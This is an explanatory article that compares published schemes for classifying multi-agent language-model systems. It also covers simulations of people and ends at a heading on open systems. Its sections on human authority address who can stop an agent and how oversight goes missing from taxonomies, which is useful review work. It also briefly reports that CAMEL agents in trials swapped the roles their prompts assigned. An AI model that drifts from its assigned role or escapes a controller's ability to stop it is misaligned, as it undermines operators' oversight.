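# Classifying multi-agent systems built on language models

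## What multi-agent language-model systems are and why people classify them

A multi-agent system built on language models is a program in which two or more AI agents work on a task together, compete, or act side by side in a simulated world. A language model turns input text into output text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and usually some tools, so that it can act, receive the result and act again. Several agents form a multi-agent system when they exchange messages or share an environment. Developers use these systems to write software, search the web, check mathematical proofs and simulate groups of people. The systems differ so much that researchers have published surveys to sort them by purpose, organization, style of communication and the roles of the agents. A survey label is the category a survey assigns to a system, such as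 "centralized" or "team".

### Agents and the connections between them

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: a reasoning policy (in practice the language model), a set of possible actions (calls to tools such as a web search), an internal memory, and a decision function π that picks the next action from the history. At step t the agent chooses an action a(t) = π(h(t)), where h(t) is its history. The environment returns an observation o(t), and the program appends the pair (a(t), o(t)) to the history for the next step. For example, an agent working on software might search the files for the word "pandas", learn that five files match, and use that result to choose its next tool call. When the history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the program shortens it, so a long-running agent may lose part of its record.

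A developer who wants several agents starts several such loops and connects them. In the simplest arrangement, the program copies one agent's output into another agent's prompt. Agents can also send messages to named recipients or post them where any agent can read them. Shared files and databases connect agents without messages, since one agent can change a file that another opens later. Many systems add an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns it to other agents and assembles the result. All the agents can run on the same model, provided that each has its own history. In most systems, each agent also has its own profile, a description of its role, skills and traits that the developer puts in its prompt.

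The user of a task-solving system usually sees little of this beyond their request and the resulting report or program. Developers see more, usually in a chat-style log that is often hundreds of exchanges long. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, interviewed eight practitioners about how they find faults in multi-agent systems, and all eight reported a high mental load in making sense of these logs. Related actions may be far apart in the log. A later step may also make up for one agent's failed step, so the record of a single agent can mislead. Someone who classifies a system from its interface alone has even less information than its developers.

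### When one agent becomes two

Most survey labels can be applied only after counting a system's agents, and researchers count them differently. Kim and colleagues call a system multi-agent only if it has more than one "reasoning locus". They count one agent when a single instance of a model does all the perception, planning and action in one sequential loop, no matter how many tools it calls or how often it criticizes its own drafts.

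In *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025) formally define an agent more broadly, as a model with an objective, an environment, an input and an output. This definition does not require a loop, so they include federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model by sending updated parameters, instead of their data, to a central server. They also include mixture-of-experts models, in which a gating mechanism selects which expert networks contribute to the output for each input.

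Researchers also disagree about a more ordinary case, Reflexion. In this method, a model attempts a task, an evaluator rates the attempt, and a further step turns the rating into written advice for the next attempt. Tran and colleagues list Reflexion as cooperation between agents. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, cite it as an ability of a single agent. Kim and colleagues name both surveys as the basis of their definition, but say that self-reflection does not make a system multi-agent. Researchers can therefore cite a survey but count agents differently than it does.

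How agents are counted can change what an experiment appears to show. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared a single model, the same model with self-reflection, and a debate between copies of it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the single model scored 63.9%, self-reflection 57.7% and debate 71.1%. Each figure has a margin of about five points, so the gaps are rough. The paper treats self-reflection as a single-agent baseline, so the multi-agent method scored highest. If self-reflection counts as multi-agent, then one multi-agent method did better than the single model and the other did worse.

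The narrower definition of a multi-agent system seems better for questions of safety. Federated learning has security problems, but they arise in training, before any agent acts on a user's behalf. A mixture-of-experts model has no internal messages that a person could read, and no expert has access to tools that another lacks. A category that includes both of these and a team of agents that can each send e-mail or delete files is too broad to support a conclusion about any of them.

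Some systems are still hard to classify. Suppose a program runs the same model with one prompt for a writer and another for a critic. Under Kim and colleagues' wording, the writer and critic are two agents if each has its own loop, and one agent if the criticism is only a step in the writer's loop. A usable test is whether a developer could stop the critic, or give it different information or tools, without changing the writer.

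Systems that use majority voting are harder to classify. Du and colleagues call a system multi-agent when several copies of a model answer separately and the most common answer is chosen. Kim and colleagues also count "independent" designs, in which the workers report to an aggregator and never to each other. But copies that share neither messages nor an environment are hard to distinguish from one model queried several times. Anyone classifying such a system should state which rule they used.

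### Five systems from 2023

Surveys illustrate their categories with a small stock of examples, and five of them turn up almost everywhere.

ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns a short description into a piece of software by working through design, coding and testing in a fixed order. Each phase is divided into subtasks, and a pair of agents handles each one, an instructor that gives directions and an assistant that responds with text or code. The two exchange messages until they agree on a solution, and only that solution, not the conversation, passes to the next phase. When an instruction is vague, the assistant can reverse the roles and ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. People can inspect the intermediate solutions.

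MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) also imitates a software company, but its agents exchange documents instead of chatting. It has five roles: a product manager who writes the requirements, an architect who turns them into file lists and interface definitions, a project manager who distributes tasks, an engineer who writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer who writes test cases. The agents post their documents to a shared message pool and subscribe to the kinds relevant to their role. An agent starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived. The engineer also runs its own code against tests, retrying at most three times.

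*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) describes a system in which a human supplies only an idea and two roles, for instance the idea of a trading bot and the roles of stock trader and Python programmer. One agent rewrites the idea as a specific task. An "AI user" (the trader) then gives one instruction at a time, and an "AI assistant" (the programmer) answers each with a solution, until the AI user declares the task complete. The prompts forbid the agents to swap roles, which agents had done in preliminary trials. Agents in those trials also repeated instructions back or got stuck in endless exchanges.

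*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) is a simulation with no task to finish, in which 25 agents live in Smallville, a town that looks like a simple video game. Each agent has a memory stream, a dated list of its observations. Before an agent acts, the program scores every memory for recency, importance and relevance, adds the three scores, and puts the highest-ranking memories into the prompt. Two or three times per simulated day, the agent also draws general conclusions from recent memories and stores them. The user can watch the agents, question them, and intervene, for example by changing the status of a stove to "burning". In the best-known run, the researchers gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and gave another a crush on a neighbor. Invitations spread through conversation, and five agents came to the party.

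Multiagent debate is more a procedure than a system. Du and colleagues put the same question to several copies of one model, then repeatedly showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own. Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. The copies almost always converged on one answer, sometimes a correct one that none of them had given at the start. They also adopted each other's answers readily, and prompts that made them less likely to do so produced longer debates and better final answers.

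All five systems are old by the standards of the field. Park and colleagues ran their town on GPT-3.5, and the debate experiments mostly used the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the scores are poor evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. The systems remain useful for comparison because their designers described them in enough detail for a reader to check a label against the mechanism, and because many authors have labeled them. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) still uses MetaGPT and Generative Agents as its examples of collaborative action.

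### Orchestrators and workers

The design common in products of 2025 and 2026 is simpler to describe than most 2023 systems. A user gives a request to an orchestrator, which splits it into parts and writes a prompt for each worker agent. The workers run their own loops with their own tools, often at the same time, and return their results. The orchestrator then assigns more work or assembles an answer. Microsoft's Magentic-One, which Sheng and colleagues use as an example, has an orchestrator that directs separate agents for web browsing, file handling and coding. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code gained a similar arrangement in early 2026. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes a lead agent that delegates research, debugging and building to teammates, which work in parallel and coordinate with each other.

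The design may be popular partly because it suits what current models do well. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a well-defined prompt and getting back a well-defined output, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

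The design has also scaled to 1,000 agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the proof took 11 days of largely autonomous work and came to 13 million lines of code. Two months later, a team of one lead agent and 999 assistants reproduced the result in 30 hours, according to *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026). The team used general tools, a shared database and layered safety controls, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). The model and the tools also changed between the two runs, so the speed-up does not measure what the extra agents contributed.

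The label "orchestrator and workers" specifies less of a system's design than it appears to. Kim and colleagues list four choices a designer still has to make: how to combine the workers' outputs into one, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory persists between rounds, and what ends the process. The label also leaves open whether workers can communicate directly, or through something like the Fermat team's shared database.

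### What people want from a classification

People classify these systems to find comparable work, to choose a design or to judge risk, and some of these uses require much more accuracy than others. Rough groups are enough for a literature search, where a misfiled paper wastes an hour of the reader's time. Guo and colleagues separate systems that solve problems from systems that simulate a world and then subdivide by field, so a reader interested in software development finds ChatDev and MetaGPT together.

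For a developer choosing a design, the label has to correspond to a real difference in performance on the kind of task at hand. Kim and colleagues tested this for five designs, keeping tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. An average difference is often good enough for this purpose, and a developer who has chosen badly can measure the result and switch.

Judging risk is the most demanding use of a classification. The harm that matters may be rare, so a label that fits average behavior can still miss it. Harm may also come from the combination of agents rather than from any one of them. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might compound into unwanted results across many, so a reviewer cannot rely only on safety tests of the individual agents. Risk also often depends on details that a broad label leaves out. For example, two systems can both count as "centralized"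 even though the orchestrator in one checks every worker's output and can reject it, while the orchestrator in the other only joins the outputs together. Someone looking for related papers can treat these as the same design, but a safety reviewer has to distinguish them because the second orchestrator will pass a worker's mistake straight to the user.

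## Choosing among the published classification schemes

Of the published surveys, six from 2024 to 2026 have classification schemes general enough to use in any field. They were written mostly to organize a fast-growing literature, so a reader who cares about risk has to check which facts about a system each scheme records.

### What each scheme sorts

The oldest of the six, by Guo and colleagues, classifies whole systems along four dimensions: the environment the agents act in, their profiles, their communication, and the way they acquire capabilities. The last covers the feedback agents receive and how they adjust to it, for example by storing successful actions in memory. A table applies the scheme to 31 entries, 11 for problem-solving systems and 20 for simulations. All 11 problem-solving entries have a label for communication structure, but seven of the simulations, including Smallville,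 have only a dash, meaning the element is not specifically mentioned. The scheme therefore seems to fit problem-solving systems better than simulations.

Tran and colleagues classify the collaboration channels within a system. A channel is a link through which particular agents work together, and they describe each one by its actors, type, structure and strategy. Channels that differ in any of these count as separate. For example, in a debate before a judge, the two debaters compete with each other while the judge cooperates with both, so one system contains channels of different types. A fifth dimension, coordination, describes how the channels are created and ordered, and whether that arrangement is fixed in advance or changes during a run. Classifying by channel is a good way to avoid giving several different relationships the same label. However, the summary tables list whole papers under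 each category, so they mostly don't show the separate channels.

The most detailed treatment of messages comes from Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey with a 2026 revision. They took their starting point from communication theory, which analyzes any exchange in terms such as source and channel, and arrived at seven dimensions on two levels. The system level has architecture, goals and protocols (the technical standards by which agents exchange messages). The internal level has four more:

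- strategy, meaning when and in what order agents communicate;
- paradigm, meaning the form in which information travels, such as direct messages or a shared board;
- object, meaning whom or what an agent communicates with;
- content, meaning what the agents exchange.

The strategy dimension records the schedule, the order in which the program calls on agents to speak or act. None of the other five schemes has a separate dimension for it. Yan and colleagues sort more than 60 systems by six of their seven dimensions, leaving out protocols because few researchers had yet studied or used them.

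The remaining three schemes start from the single agent and treat groups of agents as an extension. *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into construction (how developers build an agent), collaboration (how agents work together) and evolution (how agents improve over time). Collaboration matters most for a multi-agent system, and the survey sorts 20 collaboration methods into three architectures.

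*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, January 2026) is a survey written for engineers. It begins with a mathematical model of the agent loop in which the agent sees only part of its environment, then organizes the field into core components, cognitive architecture, learning, multi-agent systems, environments, and evaluation. The abstract lists a different set of six: perception, brain, planning, action, tool use, and collaboration. A reader who cites "the six dimensions" of this survey should therefore name them. Under multi-agent systems, the survey separates the style of interaction from the layout of the connections.

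Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, a survey revised in September 2026, use three levels: methods for single agents, for tools and for groups of agents. At the group level they cross organization with interaction, and their notation shows how the two differ. Suppose that several agents work in synchronized rounds. After round k, agent i updates its context, the information it has to work with, roughly as follows:

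C_i(k+1) = u_i(C_i(k), Y(k+1), g_i, t_i)

Here u_i is the agent's update step, Y(k+1) is the set of outputs that all the agents have just produced, g_i is the agent's goal and t_i is its tools. The organization determines which outputs in Y the agent can use. The interaction affects the agent through its goal. If the design allows goals to change, an agent may revise g_i in response to a common aim, its rivals' outputs or both. A designer can therefore change which outputs each agent sees without changing the agents' goals. The three kinds of organization and three kinds of interaction give nine basic combinations, and a system may mix them.

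### How far to trust the categories

How a survey's papers were collected matters for a literature search, and Zhao and colleagues explain this most fully. They mainly cover 2023 to 2025, with selected updates through September 9, 2026. They searched named conferences and journals with terms for agents, reasoning and tool use, and followed references from benchmarks. They also included preprints and company reports from groups they considered influential. This selection relies on their judgment, but they disclose where they used it.

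Guo and colleagues give no selection method. Tran and colleagues say they systematically analyzed existing research and deduced the main components from it, but give no search terms or inclusion criteria. If a kind of system is missing from either survey, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is rare.

Schemes that begin with a theory have a different weakness, which is that they can include categories before any systems fit them. The protocol dimension in *Beyond Self-Talk* is an example. This may help someone classifying a new system, since a category for it may already exist. Schemes drawn from existing papers are more likely to repeat whatever those papers happened to report.

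Surveys' comparisons with their predecessors deserve some suspicion. Tran and colleagues rate eight earlier surveys on four criteria and give their own the top rating on all four. They also wrongly describe the survey by Guo and colleagues as covering communication structure but not the type of collaboration. Its communication dimension includes a separate field for whether agents cooperate, debate or compete. A reader choosing a scheme should check its categories directly rather than rely on a competing survey's description.

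### What the schemes cover

The table below compares the six schemes on seven questions that might matter in classifying a system. Purpose means what the system is for. Message flow means which agents receive messages from which others, and it can be drawn as a communication graph. Authority means which agents or people can instruct, overrule or stop which other agents. Interaction means whether the agents' aims agree or conflict, and roles are what each agent is supposed to do. Owners are the parties that supply or run the agents. Failure means how the system goes wrong.

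"Yes" means a dimension, or a main table built on the scheme, records the answer. "Partly" means a category answers only part of the question or combines it with another. "No" means the scheme has no place for the answer, even if the paper discusses the subject elsewhere. The ratings involve some judgment, especially the choice between "partly" and "no".

| Scheme | Purpose | Message flow | Authority | Interaction | Roles | Owners | Failure |
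|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tran and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
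| Arunkumar and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

The published schemes cover interaction and roles fairly well. Message flow and authority are harder to separate, because three schemes (Tran et al., Luo et al. and Zhao et al.) use the same organizational labels for both. A reader who finds "centralized" in one of them cannot tell from the word alone whether it describes how messages travel or who makes the decisions.

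The published schemes barely cover who owns the agents. Yan and colleagues come closest, because two of the protocols they describe help agents from different sources work together. The Agent-to-Agent Protocol lets agents advertise their abilities on "Agent Cards" so that others can delegate tasks to them. The Agent Network Protocol lets agents find and verify each other across open networks using decentralized identifiers. But the survey's tables leave out protocols, so the survey doesn't label any system by who owns its agents.

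The schemes' entries on failure also need careful reading. Arunkumar and colleagues include security and stability under evaluation, next to cost, latency and accuracy, and Luo and colleagues have headings for security and privacy. These headings help a reader find research on failures, but they don't record what has gone wrong in a particular system. Tran and colleagues attach typical weaknesses to their categories, such as the possible collapse of a centralized system when its central node fails. That weakness is predicted from the category alone, so someone assessing a real system would still have to check whether it has a backup.

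### Who can stop an agent and who answers for it

None of the six schemes has a dimension for who can stop an agent or who is accountable for what it does. Several have a similar category that readers could easily mistake for one of these.

Guo and colleagues record whether agents receive human feedback, and they list it for three of their 31 entries: ChatDev, MetaGPT and a system for chemistry experiments. But feedback may arrive only after an agent has acted, and the person giving it may be unable to interrupt the next action.

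Yan and colleagues list humans among the possible objects of communication and mark them for about ten of the systems they survey. One of these is PeerGPT, in which agents moderate or join children's group work. A child can speak to the agent, but a reviewer cannot learn from the label whether the child, a teacher or the developer can switch it off. Yan and colleagues mention accountability only in passing, as one of the challenges of communicating with people.

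In Luo and colleagues' scheme, the central controller can be a person. They classify Coscientist, a system for scientific experiments, as centralized because a human operator assigns the agents and keeps direct control of the final plan. The same category includes LLM-Blender, whose controller is a program that compares several models' answers and merges the best ones. Of the two controllers, only the human operator can reject a plan as dangerous.

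Tran and colleagues mention levels of authority in one of their definitions but do not specify what an agent at a higher level is allowed to do. They also name "unified governance" as an open problem, meaning mainly how to assign tasks and recover from failures.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave mandatory approval and interruption out of their notation, which describes how agents reason. They treat both as constraints on execution that an agent cannot bypass. The notation includes a condition for when the process ends but does not specify who may end it. This choice is reasonable for a theory of reasoning, but it means that two systems can have identical labels even if a person can interrupt only one of them. Zhao and colleagues also include permissions and human oversight among their criteria for comparing other surveys, but their table of nine multi-agent frameworks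 has no column for either.

Arunkumar and colleagues give the most practical hint about where to find the power to stop an agent. They describe software in which developers specify the permitted steps in advance and the model makes only local decisions. In such software, the controller determines which actions are possible, when an agent may repeat a step, and where verification and escalation to a person take place. A reviewer with access to the code can therefore look for this power in the controller. To find out who is responsible for the result, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as contracts or company policy.

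Händler's taxonomy of autonomy and alignment, which is not one of these six surveys, deals more directly with control than they do. A reviewer who starts from any of the six also has to record the authority structure, including the power to stop, and each agent's principal, which is the person or organization it acts for.

### Which scheme to use for which purpose

For a literature search, the survey by Zhao and colleagues is probably the best starting point, because it is the most recent and readers can judge what its search may have missed. It is also organized by field of application, with separate chapters on areas such as health care, software engineering and social simulation. The tables of Yan and colleagues are better for finding a particular mechanism, such as systems in which agents share a board and also talk to people. The newest systems in those tables date from May 2025, despite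 the 2026 revision. The survey by Guo and colleagues is still convenient for systems from 2023, and its online list of papers covers later work.

A developer choosing a design needs to know its consequences. Zhao and colleagues are useful here too, because they relate the design to the demands of the task. In software development, tools can run the code and return feedback, whereas clinical reasoning requires evidence and review. In a social simulation, agents should keep their private goals, because forcing them to agree would change the behavior under study. The survey by Arunkumar and colleagues is more helpful once the developer starts building, since it covers memory, connections to tools, and controllers. The advantages and disadvantages listed by Tran and colleagues are best treated as hypotheses to test.

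A controlled comparison, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, is better evidence for a design decision than any of these surveys. Zhao and colleagues warn that the scores they collect come from papers with different models, prompts and computing budgets, and that these scores do not rank the frameworks. They also group general-purpose systems by model in their table, so a reader cannot use it to isolate the effect of an organizational label.

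No single scheme is enough for a risk assessment, but parts of several are worth combining. The best unit is the channel, as described by Tran and colleagues, because a reviewer can check what passes through each link and which side can refuse. Yan and colleagues' strategy and object dimensions add the schedule and the points of contact with people.

The record should also include the environment dimension of Guo and colleagues, since the possible damage depends on what the agents can change. Its categories are dated, however. They are sandbox (a simulated or virtual setting), physical (the real world, with physical objects) and none. An agent that sends real e-mail or spends real money doesn't fit any of the three well, and the survey itself classifies a financial-trading system as physical. A reviewer would do better to list each agent's actual tools and permissions than to choose among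 these categories.

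## Deciding whether a system solves tasks or simulates a world

A reviewer should identify a system's purpose first, because the purpose determines what counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into two groups. In problem solving, agents with different skills work together on a job such as writing software, controlling robots or running a chemistry experiment. In world simulation, agents play the parts of people, firms or countries, and researchers study what they do.

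Guo and colleagues sort systems by motivation, field and goals, but they give no rule for a system that seems both to solve tasks and to simulate a world. A practical test is to classify a system as solving tasks if someone will use its output as a result, such as a program or a diagnosis, and as simulating a world if someone will study the output as a record of behavior. A ChatDev user wants working software and may never read the agents' conversations, whereas the conversations are the output in Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents.

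### Purpose and communication structure

In the survey's table of 31 entries, the two groups have very different communication structures:

| Structure label | Problem solving | World simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Layered (one entry also has a shared message pool) | 3 | 0 |
| Centralized only | 1 | 0 |
| Centralized and decentralized | 4 | 0 |
| Decentralized only | 3 | 13 |
| Dash | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 20 |

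Every simulation with a structure label is "decentralized", meaning that agents communicate directly with each other, so a "layered" or "centralized" label in this table indicates a system that solves tasks. "Decentralized" is much less informative. Of the 20 entries that include it, 13 (65%) are simulations, the same share as in the whole table. The label suggests a simulation only when it appears alone, and three of those 16 entries are problem-solving systems.

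The seven entries with a dash instead of a label are the five society simulations, one of the two psychology studies and Agent4Rec. These systems are very different. Agent4Rec simulates 1,000 users of a film recommender, who never communicate with each other. Smallville also has a dash, although its agents talk to each other constantly. A dash is therefore not evidence that a system lacks structure.

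The label "decentralized" also covers a variety of systems. Guo and colleagues write that simulations manage agents and communication in diverse ways, yet they label 13 of them the same way. One is Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The players talk directly to each other, but the game program controls when they may talk and when they must vote, which a safety reviewer would want to know.

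Purpose and structure are probably linked because developers arrange the communication in a task-solving system to get a better or cheaper answer, while researchers simulating a society usually want the agents to meet as people would. But the table covers early systems, mostly from 2023, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

Yan and colleagues use purpose as well as structure to define one of their structural categories. They define a "society" architecture partly by its resemblance to human societies, and their examples are Smallville and EconAgent, an economic simulation. However, they classify POLCA, which simulates political negotiations, as a "team", so a reader who searches their tables only under "society" would miss some simulations.

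### Borderline cases

Guo and colleagues list TradingGPT, a financial-trading system, as a world simulation with a physical interface. Both labels are doubtful. In *TradingGPT*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe the system's main goal as automated trading. Agents with different attitudes to risk review market data each day and choose one of five recommendations, from significantly increasing a holding to significantly decreasing it. Each recommendation corresponds to a preset trade value. Agents that trade the same stock also debate their choices.

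TradingGPT outputs a trade, so it solves tasks by the test above. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) treats a similar system, TradingAgents, as a trading assistant that gives buy or sell advice to a human manager. In 2023, TradingGPT's designers used historical data from August 2020 to August 2023 and had not yet run their planned tests of trading performance, so its interface was not physical. The system was meant to solve a task but worked in a simulated market. Connecting it to a real brokerage account would change its environment but not its purpose, which is a good reason to record the two separately.

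Games are harder to place, because researchers may study the record of play to learn about the models instead of about people. Guo and colleagues put all their game entries under world simulation, including Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players balance conquest against domestic welfare. Its designers offer it as a benchmark to help improve cooperation between AI systems. A reviewer should record such a game as a capability test, so that playing better than people counts as a success and not as an error in simulating them.

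In some systems, a single run serves both purposes. CAMEL's paired agents write a program for the user, and researchers also collect the conversations to study how the agents behave. Such a system is better classified by each use of its output, because a single label for the software would be misleading.

### What counts as failure

A task-solving system fails when it produces a wrong result or takes a harmful action, such as buying the wrong stock or deleting a file. A simulation fails when it leads someone to a false conclusion about the people it represents. The same behavior can be a failure in one and a success in the other. For example, Social Simulacra generates posts by 1,000 imagined members for the designer of a planned online community, and some of the posts are anti-social. If the agents were always polite, the designer might wrongly conclude that the community needed no moderators.

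Ordinary safety training can make a simulation less accurate. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) describes a simulation of a town's response to water pollution. The developers tried to correct for the model's trained harmlessness, but they warn that the agents may decide too rationally and may behave more uniformly over a long run.

Failures of simulation are also harder to notice. A developer can run a faulty program and see it crash, but an inaccurate simulation of a town may look plausible. Park and colleagues had 100 participants compare interview answers given in the role of Smallville's agents, some written by people and the rest generated by four versions of the software. This test suited their aim, which was believable behavior, but it can't show whether real residents would behave the same way. A researcher would need data from real people to show that.

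A simulation can still cause direct harm if its agents have tools that work outside it, so reviewers still need to check the agents' permissions when a system is labeled a simulation.

### How closely simulations match people

Much of the recent evidence concerns simulated people who answer questions individually. The most favorable results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Participants also completed surveys and economic games, and repeated them two weeks later. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes.

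With only demographic facts about a person, the model predicted 60.4% of answers correctly. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. With the interview and other survey answers, accuracy rose to 72.8%, while people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The extra information did not improve predictions in the economic games, where the simulated players remained more rational than the real ones. This result is probably more relevant to multi-agent simulation, since the outcome of most of these games depends on what other players do.

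Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much smaller gains from personal information. They built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

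If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The results were:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlations show that the twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but still poor at it. Their averages were about as far off as an average of ten people would be. Newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall than the original GPT-4.1.

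The two studies used different measures and questions, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Interviews may help mainly with the attitudes and life circumstances that people talk about, and less with unfamiliar situations. If so, Peng and colleagues' results are the better guide for simulating responses to a new policy or product.

Results are similar for opinion polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reports that the simulations are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data missed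 the two-party margin in 14 US Senate races by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

When simulated people interact, each reacts to what the others have done, so errors can build up. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, to repeat a large human experiment. In each round, every player chose whether to cooperate with its neighbors in a network or to exploit them. The best-fitting model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later leveling off.

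On a grid of 625 players, the model's average cooperation rate was 29%, against 37% for people. The individual players varied much too little, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points against 17 for people, and they responded differently to their neighbors' earlier choices than people did. The researchers had also picked this model because it matched the human averages best, so its agreement with those averages is weaker evidence than it looks.

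In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models in 9,115 runs across five kinds of games. In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round and choose how much to put into a shared pool. Each point put in pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each player does better by keeping the points. People typically contribute about half their points at first and near 15% by the end, ten rounds later. Eight of the 11 models with enough data matched the human starting point within a preset margin. None matched the end point, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. In a simple rule-based model whose players contribute when others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, which is closer to the human pattern.

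All 12 models ran on a single consumer graphics card and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But some stronger models are also sensitive to details that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a ten-round cooperation game 30 times with each version of a prompt. The versions described the player's character in the same terms and differed only in format, such as prose or a table. Cooperation rates differed by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change in format moved another model's rate by only one point. A researcher who tries only one format and one model therefore cannot tell whether a finding reflects how people behave or how the prompt was laid out.

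### When a simulation starts to drive decisions

Companies already use simulated people to prepare for real decisions. CVS Health, a US pharmacy and health-care company, has built "agentic twins" that its leaders can use to run "what-if" exercises about customers, employees and competitors. The company tests messages and service designs on the twins before introducing changes for patients, according to Chain Drug Review's *CVS Health expands AI toolkit with generative patient simulations*. Political parties may use simulated focus groups in a similar way, a prospect Karpas (2026) discusses with two researchers in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*.

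A system's classification should change when its use does. Once someone acts on a simulation's output without first checking it against real people, a reviewer should also classify the system as task-solving. Both standards of failure then apply, so the reviewer has to ask how likely the conclusion is to be false and what harm would follow if it were. Suppose a company gets the idea for a new medication reminder from a simulation. The system is still only a simulation if the company first tries the reminder on a sample of real patients, but it is also task-solving if the company sends the reminder to everyone without that test. The agents and prompts may be identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to ask the people who receive the output what they do with it.

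The standard of evidence should rise at the same point. Ye and colleagues distinguish three uses of a simulation: suggesting hypotheses, explaining why something happens, and evaluating policies or interventions. They ask for the strictest robustness checks for the third use. Bin Tareaf concludes that current simulations support exploratory claims "and no more", although one finding, that agents form shared conventions, passed the robustness checks.

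False positives are a particular danger when choosing between interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of model results with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A manager who tests ten useless messages on such a model could conclude that most of them work.

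Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for research meant to confirm a hypothesis. Researchers collect answers from some real people, compare them with the model's predictions for the same people, and use the differences to correct a larger set of predictions. This can make an estimate more precise at lower cost without adding bias, if the method's assumptions hold. One assumption in their setting is that observations are independent. Agents that influence each other violate this assumption, so calibrating a simulated community would probably require data from many separate human groups.

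A company's own accuracy figure is a poor substitute for such a check. In IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026), a CVS representative puts the accuracy of its simulations at 85% to 95% compared with traditional research. Readers can't judge how good that is without knowing the measure and a baseline, since random answers score 63% on Peng and colleagues' measure, for example.

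## Deciding whose agents they are: open and closed systems

After a system's purpose, a reviewer should record whose agents it contains, because this determines who can correct or stop them. In a closed system, one party chooses and runs all the agents. In an open system, agents built or run by different parties can join and leave. Suppose a retailer tests its purchasing agent against a supplier agent it also wrote. If the supplier agent quotes false prices, the retailer can change that agent's prompt. Once a real supplier runs the agent, the retailer can only complain, refuse the deal or buy elsewhere.

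### What "open" meant before language models

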